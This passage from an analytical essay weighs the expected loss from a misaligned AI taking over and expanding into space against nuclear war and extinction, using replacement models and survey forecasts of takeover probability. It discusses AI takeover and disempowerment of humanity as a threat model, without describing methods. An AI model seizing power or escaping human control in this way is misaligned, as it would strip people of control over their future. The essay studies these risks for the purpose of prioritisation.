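The table compares extinction with a takeover by an expanding AI whose future is worth nothing (*m* = 0), so the loss from the takeover is always 1. The last two columns again give that loss as a multiple of the loss from the other disaster.

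| Share others would use (*r*) | Their relative value (*a*) | Loss from extinction (1 − *ra*) | Takeover compared with extinction | Takeover compared with a war with a 90% chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.84 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 0.84 | 1 | 0.16 | 6.3 | 63 |
| 0.84 | −1 | 1.84 | 0.5 | 5.4 |

Replacement makes a large difference only if *r* and *a* are both high. If aliens would fill 84 per cent of our share but produce only a fifth as much value as we would, extinction still loses 83 per cent of the value of our future. If they would do as well as us, extinction loses only 16 per cent, and a takeover is worse than extinction unless the AI's future is worth at least 84 per cent as much as ours. With *a* at 0.67, extinction loses 44 per cent, and a takeover that leads to a future of no value is 2.3 times as bad as extinction.

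The last row assumes that aliens would cause as much harm as humans would do good. Extinction is then worse than a takeover, because the AI would stop aliens from taking the galaxies. Finnveden makes a similar point about the value of survival. Compared with a case where aliens' futures are worth nothing, his *r* of 0.64 makes preventing extinction worth 1.64 times as much if aliens are this bad, and 0.36 times as much if they are as good as us.

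These figures leave out what an AI might do to its neighbours. Finnveden estimates that humanity would reach only 5 per cent of the region before anyone else, and others would hold the rest. If their territory is worth as much per galaxy as ours, and a hostile AI reduces its value by 1 per cent through war or threats, the region loses 0.95 per cent of its total value. That loss equals 19 per cent of what humanity could have gained from its own share. A human civilisation might also fight its neighbours, but it might instead trade with them and benefit both sides.

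### What Riché's figures imply for four kinds of work

Riché estimates how much replacement would change the value of four idealised kinds of work:

1. *Preventing extinction* from nuclear war and engineered pandemics makes it more likely that a civilisation from Earth settles space.
2. *Plan B work* makes a misaligned AI less likely to settle space, perhaps by training early AIs not to want to.
3. *Alignment work* makes it more likely that any civilisation from Earth that settles space has good aims.
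4. *Mixed AI safety work* splits its effort equally between making settlement more likely and making it go well.

The table gives the value of the same amount of effort in each area, as a percentage of the value of alignment work. Humanity has a 50 per cent chance of creating an aligned civilisation that settles space in the hopeful case, and a 1 per cent chance in the pessimistic case. "With replacement" means that others would recover 75 per cent of the expected value of a civilisation that started on Earth, where the expected value already accounts for the chance that this civilisation is misaligned.

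| Kind of work | Hopeful, no replacement | Hopeful, with replacement | Pessimistic, no replacement | Pessimistic, with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction | 56 | 14 | 26 | 6 |
| Plan B | 0 | 56 | 0 | 19 |
| Alignment | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mixed AI safety | 78 | 57 | 63 | 53 |

In Riché's model, replacement by others reduces the long-run value of preventing extinction by about three quarters. It is also why Plan B work has value, since a misaligned AI that stayed on Earth would leave the galaxies to others. If nobody else would ever use them, keeping the AI on Earth would achieve nothing, because Riché assumes that a misaligned AI's future is worth zero.

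The model leaves out the people a war or pandemic would kill, and it compares equal amounts of effort without accounting for how much each kind of work would achieve. Nobody has yet shown how to give an AI a lasting preference against expanding into space when the rest of its training has failed. The columns with replacement also combine Riché's high estimate of *a* with an *r* that depends on evidential decision theory. A reader who accepts causal decision theory without the self-indication assumption, and doubts that another species would evolve on Earth, should use figures close to those in the columns without replacement.

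## Likelihoods and a worked comparison

The formulas also need *p*, the probability of each catastrophe. Some published estimates give the chance of human extinction, some the chance that humans lose power for good, and some the chance that a tenth of humanity dies within five years, so they don't all belong in the same formula.

### Estimates from 2020 and 2022

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord estimated how likely each major risk was to cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He gave about one in ten for unaligned AI, one in thirty for engineered pandemics, one in a thousand for nuclear war, and one in six for all risks together. His figure for nuclear war is so low partly because it leaves out any war from which humanity would recover. In terms of the formulas, it is an estimate of *p*(1 − *q*), so the chance of war itself must be higher.

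The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held by the Forecasting Research Institute, produced separate forecasts for catastrophe and extinction. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants were a mix of specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They made forecasts and debated them in several stages, and earned rewards for explaining their forecasts and persuading one another.

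In this tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The table gives the median forecasts through 2100, with each group of experts forecasting its own subject.

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
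| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.4% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but only a fifth as likely to kill nearly everyone. Dividing each extinction figure by the matching figure for catastrophe implies that roughly one AI catastrophe in four to six would end in extinction, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 15 to 55. An essay on the results, *the extinction tournament*, suggests that participants worried more about AI because it could hunt down survivors.

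Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, report that large disagreements remained between the two groups after months of argument, with "minimal convergence of beliefs". If forecasters with good records and experts with deep knowledge can't persuade each other, an outsider has no obvious way to choose between 2 and 12 per cent.

### Newer estimates

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts asked the researchers for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the average 18.3 per cent, according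 to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey. In 2023 the median was 5 per cent and the average 16.2 per cent.

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters. In May and June 2026 it again asked about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives two sets of answers, because the experts thought the danger depended on how fast AI advances before 2030. If AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert gives a 2 per cent chance that it causes such a catastrophe by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, the figure is 10 per cent. In the faster scenario, the median expert gives a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe from any cause and attributes about two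 thirds of the danger to AI.

Few people have estimated the chance of a takeover specifically. In February 2026, 59 people prominent in work on AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25 per cent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95. One of them thought extinction less than 10 per cent likely but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. In the discussion of the results, an AI safety researcher put the chance of a takeover within ten years at about 35 per cent. If a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction, as Greenblatt guesses, that estimate implies about a 9 per cent chance that AI kills everyone.

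Current and former researchers at AI companies have recently given figures at least as high for extinction alone. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction within the next decade, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, has said about 50 per cent, without a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), which collects the last two figures, notes that they rest on different assumptions.

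There are fewer recent forecasts of nuclear war. In a 2024 Forecasting Research Institute study, the median nuclear expert gave a 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. Ten million deaths would be about one person in 800. A war on that scale would be a historic disaster, but the survivors would still have a working world economy, so both estimates are too high to use as the chance of a war that threatens civilisation.

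### What the questions count

None of these figures is exactly the *p* of a takeover. The AI Impacts question comes closest, because it covers people who survive but lose power for good. But it also covers deaths that humans cause with AI, such as a plague that terrorists design with an AI's help. The 2026 expert panel's question depends on the number of deaths, so it leaves out takeovers that kill few people and includes many disasters that aren't takeovers.

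This matters because forecasters classify disasters by cause, while the loss in the formulas depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose half of the experts' 10 per cent comes from wars and pandemics that AI helps to start, from which humanity has a 95 per cent chance of recovering, and half from takeovers that leave nothing of value. The expected loss is then 5.25 per cent of the future, instead of 10 per cent. Some of the experts thought AI was becoming so entangled with other dangers that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, so they may have counted many ordinary wars as AI catastrophes.

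The word "catastrophe" can also mean something much smaller. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of AI risk, and they gave 18 of them more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. A catastrophic outcome could be a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars, so a cyber attack that closed banks for a few weeks might qualify without killing anyone. The expert panel's median probability for an even lower threshold, at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage from AI by 2050, was 62 per cent.

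### Why the numbers are so uncertain

Nobody can work out the chance of an AI takeover by counting past cases. When asked about a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, Hinton called it "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

About eighty years without a large nuclear war is only weak evidence about the yearly risk of one. If the yearly chance were 1 per cent, the world would have had a 45 per cent chance of getting through eighty years without a large war. At 0.1 per cent, it would have had a 92 per cent chance. Our survival so far is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. Yet the chance of a large war by 2100 is about 52 per cent at the higher rate and about 7 per cent at the lower.

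Answers can also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the even-chance date for being able to automate every occupation at 2098. Machines that could do every task could surely do every job, so at least one of these dates must be badly wrong. The question about extinction seems less sensitive to wording. The pooled answers to three versions of it averaged 18.2 per cent, almost the same as for the general version. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raises a different objection, that asking about extinction at all encourages people to take the idea seriously.

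Survey results also depend on who responds. AI Impacts sent invitations to nearly 20,000 addresses, and about 10 per cent replied. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since they publish less than they used to. Most of the 59 people in the February survey had chosen careers in reducing these risks, so they were likely to think the risks were high. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on people who had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject at Harvard. They were asked nearly the same question as the AI researchers, and their median answer was about 50 per cent.

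Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that even among the AI researchers, a quarter answered 1 per cent or less and a quarter answered 25 per cent or more. A reader of the essay added that some of the optimists may expect governments to step in. Two people who agree completely about how dangerous the technology is might therefore answer 2 per cent and 20 per cent, because the first expects strict regulation and the second expects none.

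### Four cases with equal probabilities

The following cases are illustrations, not forecasts. Suppose the probability *p* is 5 per cent for both a nuclear war that threatens civilisation and an AI takeover. The difference in expected loss then depends entirely on how much value each would destroy.

In the first case, humanity has a 95 per cent chance of recovering from the war, nobody else would use the universe, and the AI's future is worth nothing. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent of the future's value, from the war and 0.05 × 1, or 5 per cent, from the takeover. The second case also assumes that others would replace 84 per cent of the lost value if humanity never recovered. This is Riché's figure for *r* when the replacements do as well as we would. In the third case, there are again no replacements, but humanity has only a 50 per cent chance of recovery and the AI's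 future is 90 per cent as good as ours.

The fourth case counts only the 8 billion people alive today. The war kills 5 billion, about as many as in the worst famine estimate, and the takeover kills 4 billion, or half, in line with Greenblatt's guess.

| Case | Assumptions | Expected loss from war | Expected loss from takeover | Takeover as a multiple of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery is likely | *q* = 0.95, *ra* = 0, *m* = 0 | 0.25% | 5% | 20 |
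| Others would replace us | *q* = 0.95, *ra* = 0.84, *m* = 0 | 0.04% | 5% | 125 |
| Recovery is doubtful, but the AI does well | *q* = 0.5, *ra* = 0, *m* = 0.9 | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.2 |
| Only present lives count | 5 billion deaths in the war, 4 billion in the takeover | 250 million deaths | 200 million deaths | 0.8 |

On the total view, with equal probabilities, the last column is (1 − *m*) divided by (1 − *q*)(1 − *ra*). Starting from the first case, either lowering *q* to 0.5 or raising *m* to 0.9 reduces the multiple from 20 to 2. The war is worse in the third case only because both changes apply. Counting only present lives is enough by itself to make the war worse.

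*m* can change the multiple the most. If it is close to 1, as Barnett believes, the takeover loses almost nothing, whatever we assume about recovery or aliens. But when recovery from the war is 95 per cent likely, *m* has to be above 0.95 before the takeover becomes the smaller loss. For people who expect a lower *m*, *q* matters more. If *m* is zero, moving *q* from 0.5 to 0.99 makes the multiple fifty times larger, whereas Riché's replacements make it only about six times larger. Even moving *q* from 0.95 to 0.99 makes it five times larger, and no historian or engineer could confidently detect that difference.

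### The same cases with reported probabilities

Both groups in the 2022 tournament answered the same question about AI and nuclear war, so its figures, though old, are easier to compare than figures from different surveys. The next table uses the tournament's medians for catastrophe in place of 5 per cent. This counts every AI catastrophe as a takeover and every nuclear catastrophe as a war that threatens civilisation, so the table is only a rough test of how much *p* matters.

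| Case | Superforecasters: war | Superforecasters: takeover | Experts: war | Experts: takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery is likely | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 12% |
| Others would replace us | 0.03% | 2.1% | 0.06% | 12% |
| Recovery is doubtful, but the AI does well | 2% | 0.2% | 4% | 1.2% |
| Only present lives count | 200 million deaths | 85 million deaths | 400 million deaths | 480 million deaths |

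On the total view, the expected loss from takeover is larger than that from nuclear war in every case. Where recovery is likely, it is 11 times as large on the superforecasters' figures and 30 times as large on the experts'. Someone who thinks takeover is only 1 per cent likely, like the least worried quarter of AI researchers, and accepts the experts' 8 per cent for nuclear war would still expect to lose two and a half times as much from takeover.

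Newer figures mostly widen the gap. With the AI researchers' median of 10 per cent for the takeover and the superforecasters' 4 per cent for the war, the expected loss from the takeover is 50 times as large in the first case. With the researchers' average of 18.3 per cent, it is about 90 times as large. The average is arguably the better figure, because someone who gives every researcher's opinion equal weight should use the average.

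If we count only people alive today, the ranking of nuclear war and AI takeover depends on whose forecasts we believe and on how many people the war would kill. The tournament counted a nuclear event as a catastrophe if it killed at least a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. If the typical catastrophe killed 1 billion people instead of 5 billion, the expected deaths would fall to 40 million on the superforecasters' figures and 80 million on the experts'. Takeover would then have the higher expected deaths on both sets of figures.

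Ord's figures already allow for recovery, so multiplying his one in a thousand for nuclear war by (1 − *q*) would count recovery twice. If we compare his figures directly, the expected loss from misaligned AI is 100 times that from nuclear war and three times that from engineered pandemics. We can also estimate *q* by combining his nuclear figure with the superforecasters'. If a nuclear catastrophe is 4 per cent likely, as they thought, and an existential catastrophe from nuclear war is 0.1 per cent likely, as Ord thought, then humanity fails to recover from one nuclear catastrophe in forty, and *q* is about 0.975.

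We can check the takeover figures in a similar way, by dividing the tournament's forecasts of AI extinction by Greenblatt's 25 per cent. This implies a takeover chance of about 1.5 per cent for the superforecasters and 12 per cent for the experts, close to what the same groups gave for an AI catastrophe. The agreement is partly luck, since Greenblatt allowed 300 years for people to die out and the forecasters stopped at 2100. Still, it supports using the catastrophe figures as a stand-in for takeover.

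### From expected loss to priorities

A large expected loss is a reason to look for ways to reduce it, but there may not be any. For a takeover, the value of preventive work is the amount by which it lowers *p*, multiplied by (1 − *m*). For a war, we can either lower *p*, which saves (1 − *q*)(1 − *ra*) per unit of probability, or raise *q*, which saves *p*(1 − *ra*) per unit.

In the first case, eliminating the 5 per cent risk of nuclear war would save 0.25 per cent of the future's value, as much as lowering the chance of a takeover from 5 to 4.75 per cent. Work on AI is therefore the better choice unless the same effort could lower the chance of war by more than 20 times as many percentage points as the chance of a takeover. In the third case, work on preventing nuclear war has the advantage, and a treaty that cut the chance of war by a tenth would do as much good as research that halved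 the chance of a takeover.

Preparing to recover from a war can be worth more than trying to prevent one. In the first case, a plan for feeding survivors that raised *q* from 0.95 to 0.96 would save 0.05 per cent of the future, twice as much as a treaty that lowered the chance of war from 5 to 4.5 per cent. On the person-affecting view, the treaty would prevent 25 million expected deaths, and the plan's value would depend only on how many people it kept from starving.

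There is hardly any good evidence on how much preventive efforts would lower the chance of a takeover. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts also judged the risks on the assumption that governments and companies took practical precautions. The number of risks they gave more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome fell from 18 to 5. This suggests they thought precautions would help a good deal, but because the threshold for catastrophe was low, most of the improvement may concern disasters far smaller than a takeover. For example, a precaution that stops a chatbot from helping with fraud might do nothing to stop a superintelligence.

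The money already going to each problem matters too, because the best opportunities tend to be funded first. In 2024, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on these risks, gave 18.4 per cent of its grant money to risks from advanced AI and 4 per cent to biosecurity and pandemics. On Ord's figures, AI has three times the expected loss of engineered pandemics, so AI got more than its proportional share from this funder. The next grant might still have been better spent on AI, since there might have been more good AI projects waiting for money, and neither problem was likely to get nearly as much as its expected loss would justify on the total view.

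Some people who think AI is very dangerous would put additional resources into problems other than misalignment. The 59 respondents to the February survey gave a median probability of 25 per cent to extinction or disempowerment, but leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into preventing a misaligned AI takeover. Nearly three quarters wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power. Those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards less. A critic thought the question was ambiguous because some respondents may have assumed that the total budget could grow, and others that it was fixed.

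More precise probabilities might not change these decisions much. Another of Hanania's readers argued that a 2 per cent chance of human extinction and a 17 per cent chance call for very similar policies, because in either case we should try to make the risk hundreds or thousands of times smaller. This seems right for a government deciding whether to act at all. But a funder with a fixed budget has to choose between projects, and a project that removes a set fraction of the risk does more than eight times as much good at 17 per cent as at 2 per cent.

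A project may also reduce both risks. Nuclear powers that trusted each other more would be less likely to go to war or to race to build an AI they couldn't control. In the first case, an agreement that lowered each probability from 5 to 4 per cent would save 1.05 per cent of the future. Nearly all of that would come from its effect on AI, even if the diplomats who negotiated it had only nuclear war in mind.
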